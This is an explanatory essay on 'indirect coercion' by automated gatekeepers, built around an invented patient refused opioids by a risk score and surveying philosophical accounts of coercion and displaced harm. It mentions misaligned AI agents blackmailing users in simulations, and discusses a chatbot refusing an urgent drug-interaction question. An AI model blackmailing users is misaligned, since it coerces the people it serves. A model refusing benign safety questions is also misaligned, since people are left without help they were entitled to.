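# Indirect coercion by AI systems that control access

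## What happens when an AI system refuses access

Indirect coercion is pressure on a person's choice that comes from removing acceptable options rather than from threats. Organisations can unintentionally put people under this pressure when they let software decide who gets a prescription, a benefit payment, a bank account or an answer to a question. Many refusals do no harm, and some prevent it. But a person who is refused still has the same need, and may meet it in a more dangerous way that the organisation has no record of. The subject involves both the philosophical question of what counts as coercion and the empirical question of where people go after a refusal.

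### One refusal from start to finish

Marta, an invented patient, is 54 and has taken the same dose of oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, since a spinal operation failed six years ago. In March her doctor retires. Over the next few months she gets her tablets from two prescribers and, because one pharmacy runs out, from two pharmacies. She pays in cash once, when her insurance lapses. In September a new clinic runs her records through software that scores each patient from 0 to 100 for the risk of opioid misuse (real clinics use similar scores). The records of people who resell pills also show several prescribers, several pharmacies and cash payments, so Marta scores 74. The clinic refuses anyone who scores 70 or above unless a doctor writes a justification. The doctor on duty has eleven more patients to see that afternoon and doesn't write one.

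Marta asks for a review, which will take three weeks, but she has only four days of tablets left. After a week of withdrawal and very little sleep, she buys thirty pills from a man her nephew knows. They look like oxycodone but contain fentanyl, a far stronger opioid, and she stops breathing after taking two. An ambulance takes her to a hospital in the next county, which keeps its records on a different system.

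The clinic's quarterly report counts one high-risk prescription prevented, which accurately describes what happened at the clinic. The hospital's record of Marta's overdose never reached the clinic. If it had, the staff might even have mistaken it for proof that the score was right, because the software had flagged her as a risk.

The clinic's decision point is a *gate*, where a system grants or refuses access to a service, a resource or information. The clinic is the *gatekeeper*, the organisation that runs the gate and is responsible for it. It stays the gatekeeper whether a doctor, a scoring program or an AI agent (an AI system that takes actions towards a goal with little step-by-step instruction) makes the decision. Marta's *option set* is the set of actions actually open to her at a given moment. Going to the dealer was already in that set, and the refusal only removed the option she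 preferred. What she does after the refusal is her *fallback*, and the overdose is *displaced harm*, meaning harm that refusals at a gate cause outside it.

Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, describes the same pattern in the regulation of AI. Controls can push risk towards places with weaker monitoring, so that harm appears to fall in the regulated domain while it rises elsewhere. This is a theoretical argument about complex systems, and how much harm moves has to be measured in each case, because some people who are refused access give up instead of looking elsewhere.

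### The four fallbacks

A person who is refused access can do one of four things: give up, wait or appeal, bypass the system, or use a substitute. Each can be harmless or harmful.

Sometimes a person who is refused access stops trying, and this can be a good outcome, as when a gambler who can't get into a betting site goes to bed. Stopping does harm when the person needed what was refused. If Marta had given up on painkillers altogether, she would still have gone through withdrawal, and perhaps lost her job because of the pain, even if she had never gone to a dealer. This harm is easy to miss because the person does nothing that anyone would notice, so the refusal looks like a success.

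Waiting or appealing does little harm when the need is not urgent. Taking three weeks to sort out a library card is a nuisance, but for someone whose body depends on a drug, a delay that long is close to a refusal. Appeals also favour people who have time to make them and know how to write them.

*Circumvention* means getting the same service despite the refusal. For example, Marta's sister might get a prescription in her own name and give Marta the tablets. This partly repairs a mistaken refusal, since Marta gets the same pharmacy-made drug, but it defeats the purpose of a correct one. Either way, the sister's medical record now lists a drug she doesn't take, and no doctor is monitoring Marta's dose.

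*Substitution* means switching to a different service or source that meets the same need. Physiotherapy or a different medicine might have served Marta better than oxycodone did. A refusal that steers a patient to one of these does some good, but buying from the dealer is also substitution.

People combine these fallbacks. Marta waited first and substituted later. The clinic didn't choose her fallback, but it had some influence, because two or three weeks' supply during the review would have made waiting bearable. A gate does good overall only if it prevents more harm than all the fallbacks cause, and the clinic has figures, at best, only for the harm prevented.

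### How an automated gate decides

The system first receives data, such as Marta's prescription and pharmacy records, a job applicant's CV, or the text of a question to a chatbot. A model then turns the data into a score or a judgement. Often the model is a classifier, a program that sorts new cases into categories based on past ones and usually produces a number. A large language model, the kind behind chatbots, can instead process a doctor's letter and return a verdict in words, such as "insufficient documentation". Next, a threshold or rule turns this output into a decision. Marta's clinic has a simple rule that a score of 70 or above means refusal. With a language model, the rule can be harder to find because it may lie partly in written instructions and partly in the model's training. Finally, a person may review the result.

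The value of that review depends on which cases reach it and in what state. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a similar gate, which controls which of an AI agent's own actions may go ahead. The gate first applies rules that deny some actions unconditionally, then rules that approve others automatically, and sends the rest to a human. Too many requests cause "approval fatigue", in which people click approve by reflex, while too few let irreversible damage through. Applying this design to patients would create two problems. Anyone who falls under a denial rule would never reach a human. And where refusal is the default and an exception takes extra writing, as at Marta's clinic, a tired reviewer's reflex would be to let the refusal stand.

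A *wrongful refusal* is a refusal of someone who was entitled to access or would have used it harmlessly. The opposite error, a wrongful approval, gives access to someone who then suffers or causes harm through it. The two groups overlap in their scores, so in practice no threshold avoids both errors. Suppose that 1,000 patients ask the clinic for opioids and that 50 of them would come to harm from the prescription. With invented but unremarkable figures, three thresholds might work out like this:

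| Refuse at or above | Patients refused | Of these, would have come to harm | Wrongful refusals | Wrongful approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 25 | 12 | 13 | 38 |
| 70 | 100 | 30 | 70 | 20 |
| 50 | 250 | 42 | 208 | 8 |

Lowering the threshold from 70 to 50 spares 12 more patients a harmful prescription but causes another 138 to be wrongly refused, between eleven and twelve for each patient spared. Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other, so whether the change is worthwhile depends on how bad each error is. A more accurate model could reduce both.

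The clinic is badly placed to judge that. It may well learn from its files or a court case that a patient overdosed on tablets it prescribed, but it gets no comparable evidence about a patient it wrongly refused, because nobody can observe how she would have fared with the prescription. A gatekeeper that adjusts its threshold in response to the mistakes it hears about will therefore tend to make the threshold stricter. The 30 patients in the third column, whom the clinic correctly picked out at a threshold of 70, can also go to the dealer, so a refusal can leave a patient worse off than the prescription would have, even when the prediction was correct.

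### Pressure without a threat

On the standard account, the clinic did not coerce Marta, because it used no force and made no threat. In *Coercion*, an entry for the *Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, Kiener defines coercion as the use of force or threats to control a person's actions. He adds that almost all theorists think only a person or group can coerce someone, and that circumstances alone cannot.

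The system didn't persuade or manipulate Marta either. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) separates these by awareness and assent. People who know they are being influenced are persuaded if they meaningfully assent to it and coerced if they don't. People who don't know are manipulated. A clinic chatbot that set out the evidence on long-term opioid use, and left the prescription available, would be persuading Marta. A patient website that misstated the risks to discourage her would be manipulating her. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) says that manipulation typically bypasses a person's rational capabilities, but Marta reasoned well enough about the poor options she had.

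The awareness test leaves some cases unclear. Carroll and colleagues themselves call it coercive power when a search engine hides results from a user who relies on it, although the user may never notice. Marta was partly aware, since she knew about the refusal but not about the score.

An AI system that issues threats is a different problem. *A Mechanism-Based Approach to Mitigating Harms from Persuasive Generative AI* (2024) described coercive capabilities in AI as largely hypothetical, but *How are AI agents used?* (2026) noted that misaligned agents, those whose behaviour departs from what their developers intended, had blackmailed their users in simulations. Blackmail involves a demand, whereas the clinic's software made no demand of Marta, and the clinic would have been appalled to learn where she went. The word "coercion" is awkward here because a coercer normally wants the victim to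 do what the victim ends up doing.

No settled definition resolves this. Kiener reports that some theorists deny that a single concept covers all the contexts in which people speak of coercion, and *How to Do Away with Coercion in the Law* (2022) finds the idea throughout the law, somewhere between everyday language and semi-technical terms. The meaning of "indirect coercion" is no more settled. American judges use the term for conditions on public money. The U.S. Supreme Court (2017), in a case about a church that a state had refused a subsidy, repeated that the constitutional protection of religion covers "indirect coercion or penalties" as well as outright bans. In the excerpts in the National Constitution Center's *Espinoza v. Montana Dept. of Revenue (2020)*, Justice Stephen Breyer, who dissented, asks why funding only public schools would coerce religious parents any less than funding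 scholarships only for secular private schools. The same worry applies to any system that controls access. Every such system refuses somebody, so a definition that makes each refusal coercive is useless.

In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) imagine a personal AI assistant that won't buy meat because its built-in constraints forbid it. They argue that if this coerces the user, the coercer is whoever set the constraints, and the coercion is indirect because it happens through the AI. But the refusal is coercive only if the user can't easily buy meat some other way. Similarly, a supermarket that sells only vegan products doesn't coerce customers who can freely shop elsewhere.

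Here, *indirect coercion* means pressure on a person's choice that comes from removing acceptable options, without a threat and often without intent. This definition keeps the condition about alternatives and leaves responsibility with the gatekeeper, but unlike much of the philosophical literature, it doesn't require that anyone meant to apply pressure. By this definition, the clinic coerced Marta unless she could get another acceptable treatment in time. Whether the refusal was justified remains open. The definition also separates coercion from displaced harm, since a patient with three decent clinics nearby may still go to a dealer, and a patient with none may endure the refusal unharmed.

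### What AI changes

This kind of pressure is much older than computers. In a recommendation on labour policy, the International Labour Organization (1930) warned governments against indirectly pushing people into wage work. Its examples included taxes that would compel people to find an employer and restrictions on land that made it hard to live by independent farming. Such measures could leave a farmer with no choice but wage work, even if nobody threatened him.

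Software can apply a refusal to more people, and faster, than a human clerk can. A strict clerk affects one queue, whereas a threshold lowered from 70 to 60 on a Monday morning applies that day to every patient at every clinic on the system. Marta was refused in seconds, but her review would have taken three weeks, and she found the dealer before it would have finished. The speed also benefits some people. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (2025) notes that people marked "low-risk" may get less bureaucracy or preferential access to services. For them, the same system may be an improvement.

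Uniform decisions probably matter more, because they affect whether a person who is refused can go elsewhere. If five clinics each independently refused one patient in ten, the chance of all five refusing the same patient would be 0.1⁵, or one in 100,000. If all five run the same software on the same records, the chance is one in ten. Real doctors' decisions are not fully independent, since they work from similar files and guidelines, but the gap would remain wide even after a large correction for this. Different systems can also agree without being right, and *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* attributes such agreement to shared architecture, training data and evaluation criteria. The same problem could arise in hiring. *Beneficent Intelligence* (2023) points out that as job openings move online, firms could coerce applicants by demanding more private information in return for access to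 them. An applicant could refuse one firm and apply elsewhere, unless the whole industry asked for the same data.

Replacing staff with AI agents can also remove people who could have cleared up a refusal. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), each handover of human judgement to AI agents can look reasonable and stay well controlled while people gradually lose the ability to direct their own lives. Fully automated arrangements may replace those with a human in the loop because they are faster and more efficient, and companies' risk assessments give little weight to the losses, which are not economic. *How are AI agents used?* is more sceptical and calls the structural risks of AI agents mostly theoretical so far. The loss at Marta's clinic is smaller and more concrete. A receptionist at her old practice would have known that her doctor had retired and could have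 explained the two prescribers in a single phone call, but the software had no field for that explanation.

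## When narrowing someone's choices counts as coercion

Indirect coercion is a contested idea because most philosophers who write about coercion look for a threat, and a plain refusal contains none. Whether a given refusal counts as coercion depends partly on whether an account starts from the person under pressure or from the party applying it. Anderson's *Of Theories of Coercion, Two Axes, and The Importance of the Coercer* finds that most work since 1969 has started from the person under pressure and asked how a threat changes that person's situation.

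### Threats and baselines

The modern debate began with Robert Nozick's essay *Coercion* (1969). In the slightly simplified version that Anderson gives in the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy*, one party, P, coerces another, Q, if and only if all of these hold:

- P aims to stop Q from choosing a certain action.
- P tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive to Q than holding back.
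- Q believes P.
- Q holds back, partly to make that consequence less likely.

A robber with a gun meets every condition. Marta's clinic fails the second, because nothing it told her depended on what she did next. The first condition is too strict, because a coercer doesn't have to want obedience. *Coercion: Nozick*, a 2026 course handout, gives the example of a robber who has bet that his victim won't pay. He hopes she will refuse and fully intends to shoot her if she does, but if she pays, he has still coerced her. The clinic didn't threaten Marta, but if it had, its dismay at where she went would be no defence.

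Threats and offers can have the same wording. As Anderson points out, "your money or your life" could come from a robber or from a company selling a cure. Nozick tells them apart by comparing the proposal with a *baseline*, the "normal or natural or expected course of events". Refusing a threat would leave the person worse off than the baseline, while refusing an offer wouldn't. Nozick's phrase can mean either what usually happens or what ought to happen.

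The usual course of events and the morally required one give different baselines in two of Nozick's examples. In the first, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating if the slave does some task. This is better for the slave than an ordinary day, but morality forbids the beatings, so Nozick uses the moral baseline and calls the proposal a threat. He uses the usual baseline in the second example, which *Power conferring legal rules as coercive offers?* examines. A drug dealer who usually sells an addict a dose for $20 now demands an unpleasant task as well. If morality requires the dealer to sell nothing, the proposal leaves the addict no worse off than the moral baseline would. Nozick still calls it a threat because it is worse for the addict than the usual sale. His rule is to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers.

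The rule has awkward results. *Coercion: Frankfurt*, a companion handout (2026), reports Harry Frankfurt's objection that a merchant who raises his prices leaves customers worse off than they expected, but has only made them a worse offer. Giving preferences even more weight doesn't solve the problem. Anderson notes that customers would like free electricity, so if the baseline were built entirely on their wishes, an ordinary warning about an unpaid bill would count as coercion.

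Joel Feinberg's lecherous millionaire, a thought experiment from 1986, shows how much a judgment of coercion depends on the baseline to which a proposal is compared. A woman's child will die without treatment that she can't afford. A millionaire will pay for it if and only if she has sex with him. If the baseline is what would have happened had he stayed away, the child dies, so he has made an offer that adds to her options. But if a very rich man ought to save a dying child when he easily can, the baseline is that the child gets treatment, and the same proposal is a threat to withhold it.

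David Zimmerman proposed another baseline, the situation the person would be in if the proposer weren't interfering. His example, as Anderson tells it, is an employer who offers a pittance to a destitute islander while preventing anyone from building a boat. By this test, the millionaire coerces the woman only if he has interfered, for example by stopping a charity from paying. Otherwise he may be exploiting her. Feinberg rejected baselines. In his view, Kiener reports, an offer coerces when it leaves a person no choice except to comply or suffer something unacceptable, whether or not the proposer helped cause her situation.

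Refusing access has the same ambiguity. The clinic's refusal left Marta, who had taken oxycodone for six years, worse off than she expected to be, but no worse off than if she had never gone there. By a moral baseline, the answer depends on whether a patient in her condition has a claim to treatment, and she and the clinic would disagree about that. A gatekeeper that treats "no service" as the baseline can describe any access it grants as a favour.

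### No acceptable alternative

Allen Wood's account of coercion (2014) doesn't require a threat. Carroll and colleagues summarise it as limiting a person's acceptable choices to a single option. The coercer relies on the victim reasoning well, since a rational person will take the one acceptable option left. This is closer to what happened to Marta, but it doesn't fit exactly, because withdrawal was unacceptable and, by most standards, so was buying pills from a stranger. Read strictly, Wood's definition covers a refusal that leaves one acceptable option but not a refusal that leaves none. Since leaving none is worse, the sensible reading is that coercion also includes forcing someone to pick the least bad of several unacceptable options.

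Whether narrowing someone's choices counts as coercion then depends on what makes an alternative "acceptable". Feinberg measured pressure by how frightening or unwelcome the person finds the alternatives. Anderson objects that someone terrified of being patted on the back would count as coerced by the threat of a pat. Serena Olsaretti, as Kiener describes her view, uses an objective list of needs instead. Gatekeepers have a practical reason to prefer Olsaretti's standard, because a benefits office can find out whether a claimant will lose his home but has no good way to measure how frightened he is.

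Joseph Raz argued in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) that an autonomous life requires certain mental abilities, independence from coercion and manipulation, and an adequate range of options. He imagined two people who lack autonomy even though nobody is coercing them, because their options are inadequate. One is a man who has fallen into a pit, where he has enough food but can decide only such things as whether to eat now or later. The other is a woman alone on an island with a predator that hunts her constantly, so every decision she makes is about staying alive.

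Raz lists independence from coercion separately from adequate options, so a refusal can damage someone's autonomy without coercing them. His example of the man in the pit also shows why counting options is a poor test. If a gatekeeper refuses a patient, the forty wellness apps she can still choose from are not adequate options, because none of them treats her pain.

### Controlling what people need

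In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), Friedrich Hayek defined coercion narrowly, as making one person's actions serve another's purposes. He denied that a famous painter coerces anyone by charging a fortune for a portrait. But he also described an oasis where people have settled expecting to buy water at a reasonable price. If another spring then dries up and they must do whatever the owner of the remaining spring demands or die, Hayek considered that a clear case of coercion.

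To coerce others, the owner of a spring must control something vital, have no competitor, and be willing to exploit the position. Joan McGregor's account of coercion in markets, which Anderson sets out, has similar elements. The weaker party depends on the stronger, and the stronger can affect whether some serious evil befalls the weaker and takes advantage of this. By these standards, a benefits office that controls something vital but merely makes mistakes does not coerce claimants, because it is not exploiting its position.

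To protect people from an owner's whims, Hayek suggested making a monopolist treat all customers alike. Software does this rather well, since it applies the same threshold to everyone. But a badly chosen threshold can still leave some people in the oasis without water, and Hayek's safeguard was never meant to prevent that.

Robert Hale, an American lawyer and economist, had gone much further in *Coercion and Distribution in a Supposedly Non-Coercive State* (1923). Property law forbids a hungry man to take a loaf from a shop without the owner's consent, so he must pay. Unless he owns something that others want, he can get money only by working on terms that some employer accepts. Each owner's refusal has force because the state backs it. On Hale's view, employers coerce workers by withholding wages, and workers coerce employers by withholding labour. He treated whether a particular act of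 coercion was justified as a separate question, and did not conclude that they were all wrongdoers.

Hale's argument shows how refusals that look alike can differ. When Marta's clinic declined to prescribe oxycodone, it also withheld legal permission to buy it, since no pharmacist may sell her the drug without a prescription. The clinic and the law together kept her from buying a drug she could have paid for herself. When a chatbot declines to answer a question, the law usually still lets the user look for the answer elsewhere. A problem with Hale's view is that it counts every shop as coercive. If a baker and a loan shark both coerce their customers, calling an act coercive no longer gives us a reason to object to it.

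Nozick resisted this kind of conclusion in his later book, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He imagines twenty-six women and twenty-six men who all want to marry, and who all agree on how desirable each member of the other sex is. The most desirable pair marry, then the next, until the last two can only marry each other or stay single, though each would have preferred any of the other twenty-five partners. Nozick says that they still marry voluntarily, because the people whose choices narrowed their options had a right to make those choices. He says the same of a worker who must take a job or starve. He also denies that people gain a say over something by coming to depend on it. If you lend some people your bus for a year and they organise their lives around it, they get no say in whether you take it back.

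This is a strong defence for a gatekeeper that owns its service, though Nozick put limits on it. Elsewhere in the book, he denied that the owner of the only water hole in a desert may charge whatever he likes. The defence also makes a person's freedom depend on whether the gatekeeper had a right to refuse them. Suppose two patients have the same pain, the same four days of tablets and the same dealer. If one was refused through a clerical error and the other was refused within the clinic's rights, Nozick's test implies that only the first patient's trip to the dealer was involuntary. Zimmerman objects to rights-based tests in *Coercive Wage Offers* (1981), arguing that coercion is wrong because it undermines freedom. If he is right, we have to know whether someone was free before we can judge whether the refusal wronged them, whereas Nozick's test has us judge the refusal first.

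### Three refusals compared

Three invented cases show where the accounts part company.

Ray has lost his warehouse job and is entitled to help with his rent. The benefits software wrongly matches him to the record of a well-paid man with the same name and date of birth, and refuses his claim. His rent is due in nine days. No bank will lend to him, but a man on his housing estate will lend him money at a ruinous interest rate.

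Kyle belongs to a social network that closes the accounts of people who send abuse. He sends a stranger abusive messages for a month, and the network bans him. He can use several other networks, including one with hardly any moderators.

A friend gives Ines a pill at a party. She asks a chatbot whether it's dangerous to take with her antidepressant, and the chatbot declines to discuss illegal drugs. She could leave the pill alone, ring a poisons helpline or look for an answer on a forum.

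| Account | Ray borrows from the lender | Kyle moves to another network | Ines takes her chances with the pill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nozick (1969): a threat that works | Not coerced | Not coerced, since the threat failed | Not coerced |
| Nozick (1974): did others have the right to limit the options? | Not voluntary | Voluntary | Voluntary, if the developer owes her no answer |
| Feinberg: a proposal she or he can't acceptably refuse | Severe pressure, but no proposal from the office | Not coerced | Not coerced |
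| Wood: one acceptable option left | Coerced, if the loan is the only way to keep his home | Not coerced | Not coerced |
| Raz: an adequate range of options | Range inadequate | Range adequate | Range adequate |
| Hayek: a necessity used to direct someone | Controls a necessity, but directs nobody | Not coerced | Not coerced |
| Hale: a legally backed power to withhold | Coerced | Coerced, mildly | Hardly coerced |

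Only one case in the table involves a real threat, and few people would object to it. The network warned Kyle in its rules that it would close his account if he abused people. If he had behaved himself for that reason, the case would have met Nozick's 1969 conditions for coercion. He kept abusing people, so the attempt failed and the network carried out its threat by banning him. Ray is in by far the worst position, but his case doesn't meet those conditions because nobody demanded anything of him. This is a good reason not to use the threat-based account alone to decide which refusals deserve scrutiny.

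Under the definition that requires a lack of acceptable options, Ray's refusal is indirect coercion and Kyle's isn't. Ines's case depends on small details. While she is still holding the pill, she has an acceptable alternative. If she has already swallowed it and feels ill, she needs an answer within minutes, and the refusal leaves her an acceptable option only if she can reach a helpline or an ambulance.

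### How AI researchers use these accounts

Carroll and colleagues attribute coercive power to search engines. This follows from Wood's definition, because search engines and some other recommender systems (programs that select what a user sees) implicitly determine which options the user can choose from. But their test is narrower than Wood's, because it also requires that the system hide results "in order to better meet its own objectives". It would cover a search engine that buries a clinic's page to sell advertising, but not one that buries the page because of a bug, even though the patient can't find the clinic in either case.

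*Beneficent Intelligence*, by London and Heidari, formally defines coercion in terms of capabilities, the philosophical term for what a person is able to do and be. A person's resources, abilities and society determine the set of lives open to them. Someone coerces that person by using force or a threat to make them choose from a restricted set, without having an independent right to impose the restriction. The threat condition comes from Nozick and the rights condition from Alan Wertheimer, who held that a coercive threat proposes to make people worse off than they ought to be. Ray isn't coerced under this definition either.

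The model does better with two conditions that apply to any interaction, coercive or not. Let Q* be the part of Q in which the person reaches a minimum level of every basic capability, such as bodily health and control over one's environment. If Q* contained something before the interaction, it must still contain something afterwards:

Q*′ ≠ ∅

The other condition protects the person's own plans. Let M be the set of available lives that no other available life beats by the person's considered values, v. For every life b in M, there must remain some life b′ that is at least as good:

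for every b in M there is a b′ in Q′ such that v(b′) ≥ v(b)

A gatekeeper may therefore remove options, even many, provided the person stays above the minimum and can still live as well as before by their own standards. Losing one of six interchangeable pharmacies violates neither condition, but losing the only drug that lets Marta work could violate both.

Ray's case shows that the model still has the baseline problem. If the office had stopped a payment he was already receiving, it would have emptied his Q* and broken the first condition. But he was making a new claim and had no other income, so his Q* may have been empty to begin with. The first condition doesn't cover that case, and London and Heidari add only a minimal duty not to impede the person further. The office pushed Ray below the minimum only if his starting set includes a benefit that he was entitled to but had never received.

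The model implies that relying on an AI service for something essential raises the stakes, even for people who adopted it freely, because an error now threatens their freedom or well-being. This is in tension with Nozick's bus example. An owner may have every right to take the bus back and still have a reason to give the passengers notice.

*SHAPE* (Bezou-Vrakatseli, Brückner and Thorburn, 2023) gives designers a list of reasons why influence might be unethical, grouped under secrecy, harm, agency, privacy and exogeneity (serving interests other than those of the person influenced). Removing options comes under agency. A system can do this explicitly by refusing, implicitly by never providing the means to do something, or in effect by making an option too burdensome to use. A benefits website with no button for "this isn't my salary" removes an option implicitly, and a nine-hour telephone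 queue removes one in effect, but neither would appear in a log of refusals.

Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues use "coercion" only for cases where the person has no choice or no acceptable choice. They also point out that people often welcome fewer options, as when they follow a recipe. The test is therefore more useful for helping a designer find cases to examine than for deciding whether those cases are coercive. It would flag all three of the invented refusals, including Kyle's.

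### Responsibility for what happens next

Even if the clinic was wrong to refuse Marta, she chose to buy the pills and the dealer chose to sell them. In *Causation in the Law* (1959), H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed human act normally breaks the causal chain between an earlier wrong and a later harm. If a builder leaves a ladder outside a house and a burglar climbs it, we say that the burglar caused the loss. This principle protects gatekeepers such as the clinic, because nearly every alternative a refused person turns to involves somebody's decision.

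The defence that a person's free, deliberate and informed choice breaks the chain of causation protects some gatekeepers better than others. Kyle's decision to harass someone on another network is free, deliberate and as informed as it needs to be, so he is to blame for the harassment. Ray's loan is deliberate but hardly free, and Hart and Honoré themselves didn't treat acts done under duress or to escape danger as fully voluntary. Ines is free enough, but she lacks the information she asked for. It would be strange for a developer to say that her informed choice broke the chain when its own refusal had kept her uninformed. This argument against the developer is weaker if she knew how little information she had, since a person can knowingly gamble, and weaker still if she could have got the answer from a helpline in two minutes.

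Foreseeability also matters, because some duties exist to guard against what other people will do. In *Stansbie v Troman* (1948), an English court held a decorator liable after he left a client's house unlocked and a thief walked in. The thief acted freely and deliberately, but the point of locking the door was to keep thieves out. A clinic that takes on opioid-dependent patients arguably has a similar duty not to leave them in withdrawal, but a social network has no such duty to keep Kyle away from other networks, even if it can guess where he will go.

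Blaming one person need not reduce the blame another deserves. The dealer who sells fentanyl as oxycodone is fully to blame for doing so, and the clinic may still be to blame for a careless refusal. The software itself doesn't share the blame. According to Bezou-Vrakatseli and colleagues, most machine ethicists and policymakers currently place moral responsibility on the people who design or deploy such systems.

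A gatekeeper might also appeal to intention. The doctrine of double effect, which the same paper summarises, holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a foreseen side effect of doing good, even when it would be wrong to cause that harm as a means. The clinic wanted to prevent addiction and did not intend Marta's overdose. But the usual versions of the doctrine also require the good to be large enough to justify the side effect. The clinic never found out where refused patients went, so it could not weigh the harm to them against the good it hoped to do.

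People who are refused may also harm others, and whether the refusal was coercive affects how much they are to blame. Suppose that Ray, instead of borrowing, takes his neighbour's rent money. Anderson separates two defences. Ray could be *excused* if panic had left him unable to do otherwise, or *justified* if taking the money was permissible in his circumstances. Most people under pressure still act deliberately, so justification is usually the more relevant defence, but it is hard to define. The proposal that people aren't to blame if they choose the lesser evil is too broad, because it would allow a surgeon to take one person's spare kidney without consent to save another person's life. Wertheimer's test is whether the victim was entitled to give in to the pressure, which seems right but gives little guidance about where the entitlement ends. An eviction notice might entitle Ray to break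 a promise, but probably not to steal his neighbour's rent money.

### Threatening to do worse

If gatekeepers must consider what people will do after a refusal, people may start threatening harm to gain access. Kyle could tell the network that he will publish his victim's address elsewhere unless it restores his account. A rule that treats the predicted harm as a reason to let him back in would reward him for being dangerous, while better-behaved users who lost their accounts would get nothing.

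Anderson explains that if we readily excuse people for giving in to threats, giving in becomes more reasonable, and so does threatening, since people known to resist are poor targets. By contrast, people's willingness to shelter from storms doesn't make storms more likely.

Many fallbacks would happen whether or not they put pressure on anyone. Marta would have gone into withdrawal whatever policy the clinic announced, and a reputation for firmness wouldn't have reduced her need for the tablets. *Coercion: Nozick* illustrates Nozick's distinction between threats and warnings with an employer facing a union vote. Suppose the employer says the factory will close if the union wins. This is a threat if he would rather keep it open and has committed himself to closing it to scare the voters. It's a warning if he would close it anyway and just wants them to know. A patient who says she'll end up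 buying pills on the street is usually giving a warning.

A threat and a warning can use the same words, and a doctor can't always tell which she is hearing. If a clinic becomes known for prescribing to anyone who mentions a dealer, more patients will mention dealers. This is still a valid objection to granting access based on what individual patients say. A gatekeeper can instead find out what happened to the last few hundred people it refused and set its policy accordingly. A patient gains nothing by exaggerating if her own prediction doesn't affect her case.

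Counting a harm also doesn't oblige the gatekeeper to grant access. The network can take Kyle's message seriously by warning his victim and calling the police, while leaving the ban in place. Tiding Marta over during the review would not have settled whether she should have a long-term prescription. Measures like these help people who are telling the truth and leave people who are lying with much less to gain.

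### "Someone worse will supply it"

Sellers can also use the concern for displaced harm as an excuse. An arms dealer, a pharmacist who sells opioids without prescriptions, and a company whose chatbot answers anything can all say that their customers would otherwise buy from someone with fewer scruples. Accepting that argument from all of them would mean excusing nearly every sale.

Bernard Williams described a well-known case in 1973. George, a chemist who badly needs work, is offered a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He objects to such weapons, but if he declines, the job will go to a man who will pursue the research much more enthusiastically. Judged only by its consequences, taking the job is the right choice. Williams thought this reasoning was too quick because it gives no weight to whether George or someone else does the work. Someone who accepts his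 point can hold that a gatekeeper has a special responsibility for harm it does directly, even when refusing to do it would lead to slightly more harm overall.

The excuse also has weaknesses for people who care only about consequences. It assumes that the buyer will go elsewhere. If only one refused buyer in ten does, and the others give up without harm, the rival's product has to be more than ten times as harmful for refusing to do more damage than selling. Sellers rarely offer evidence of how many buyers would go elsewhere or how much more harmful the rival's product is. The argument is also circular when every supplier uses it. Five pharmacies can each defend careless sales by pointing to the other four, although customers would have nowhere worse to go if all five stopped.

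If people would otherwise turn to a worse supplier, a seller has a reason to offer them something better, but not to carry on business as usual. A clinic that prescribes to Marta because the alternative is a street dealer has a reason to provide what makes it better than the dealer, such as a known dose and regular checks. The same reasoning gives a chatbot developer grounds to tell Ines about a dangerous drug interaction, but not to help her find more pills. A seller who cuts the same corners as the worse supplier can't use this excuse, because it depends on the seller being better.

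### What depends on the word "coercion"

A threat can be coercive for one purpose and not for another. In Kiener's example, someone threatens to break your window unless you kill a person. The threat may well count as wrongful interference with you, but it is far too minor to reduce your blame for the killing. If the same threat were used to make you consent to a medical procedure, it might also be too minor to invalidate your consent, since you could refuse and claim compensation for the window.

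Ray's case raises all of these issues, and the answers needn't match. The office may have wronged him by refusing a benefit he was entitled to, but that doesn't show that he may rob his neighbour. Whether his agreement with the lender binds him depends partly on what the lender knew and did. Anyone who argues that the refusal was coercive should therefore say what conclusion they draw from it, because the evidence needed for one conclusion may be irrelevant to another.

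The amount of displaced harm doesn't depend on whether the restriction counts as coercion. If Kyle drives a stranger off another network, that harm belongs in an assessment of the ban, even though most of the accounts of coercion imply that he wasn't coerced. Counting the overdoses that follow a clinic's refusals requires knowing how many patients turned to street drugs, what happened to them, and what would have happened if the clinic had prescribed. Nozick and Hale could agree on that count even if they disagreed about whether each refusal was coercive.

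## How to calculate displaced harm

Whether a refusal reduces harm depends on how harmful access would have been and on what people do without it. For each unit of refused activity,

net effect = h₀ − Σ sⱼhⱼ

Here h₀ is the harm that would have followed if the gate had granted access. Each j is a fallback, sⱼ is the share of refused activity that moves to it, and hⱼ is the harm per unit of that activity. Giving up also counts as a fallback, so the shares add up to 1, and its hⱼ is the harm of going without. The gate reduces harm if the result is positive and increases it if the result is negative. The unit can be a patient, a message or, for age checks on websites, an hour of browsing, as long as it stays the same throughout.

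### The break-even harm ratio

Take an invented gate and set h₀ at 1. After a refusal, 60% of people stop and come to no harm. Another 15% get round the gate and do exactly what they would have done anyway, at a harm of 1. The remaining 25%, the *diversion share*, move to a substitute. How much harm they do or suffer there, compared with h₀, is the *harm ratio*. If it is 3, the net effect is

1 − (0.60 × 0 + 0.15 × 1 + 0.25 × 3) = 0.10

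so the gate cuts harm by 10%. If the ratio is 4, the same sum gives −0.15, and the gate raises harm by 15%. The gatekeeper can't tell these cases apart from its own records, because the same number of people have left in both.

The gate breaks even when the net effect is zero. With r for the harm ratio, that means 1 − 0.15 − 0.25r = 0, so r = 0.85 / 0.25 = 3.4. More generally, let c be the share who get round the gate at unchanged harm, g the harm from going without (per refused unit, as a fraction of h₀) and d the diversion share. Then

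break-even ratio = (1 − c − g) / d

Doubling the diversion share therefore halves the ratio at which the gate starts to do damage. With c still at 15% and no harm from going without:

| Diversion share | Share who stop | Break-even harm ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 17 |
| 10% | 75% | 8.5 |
| 25% | 60% | 3.4 |
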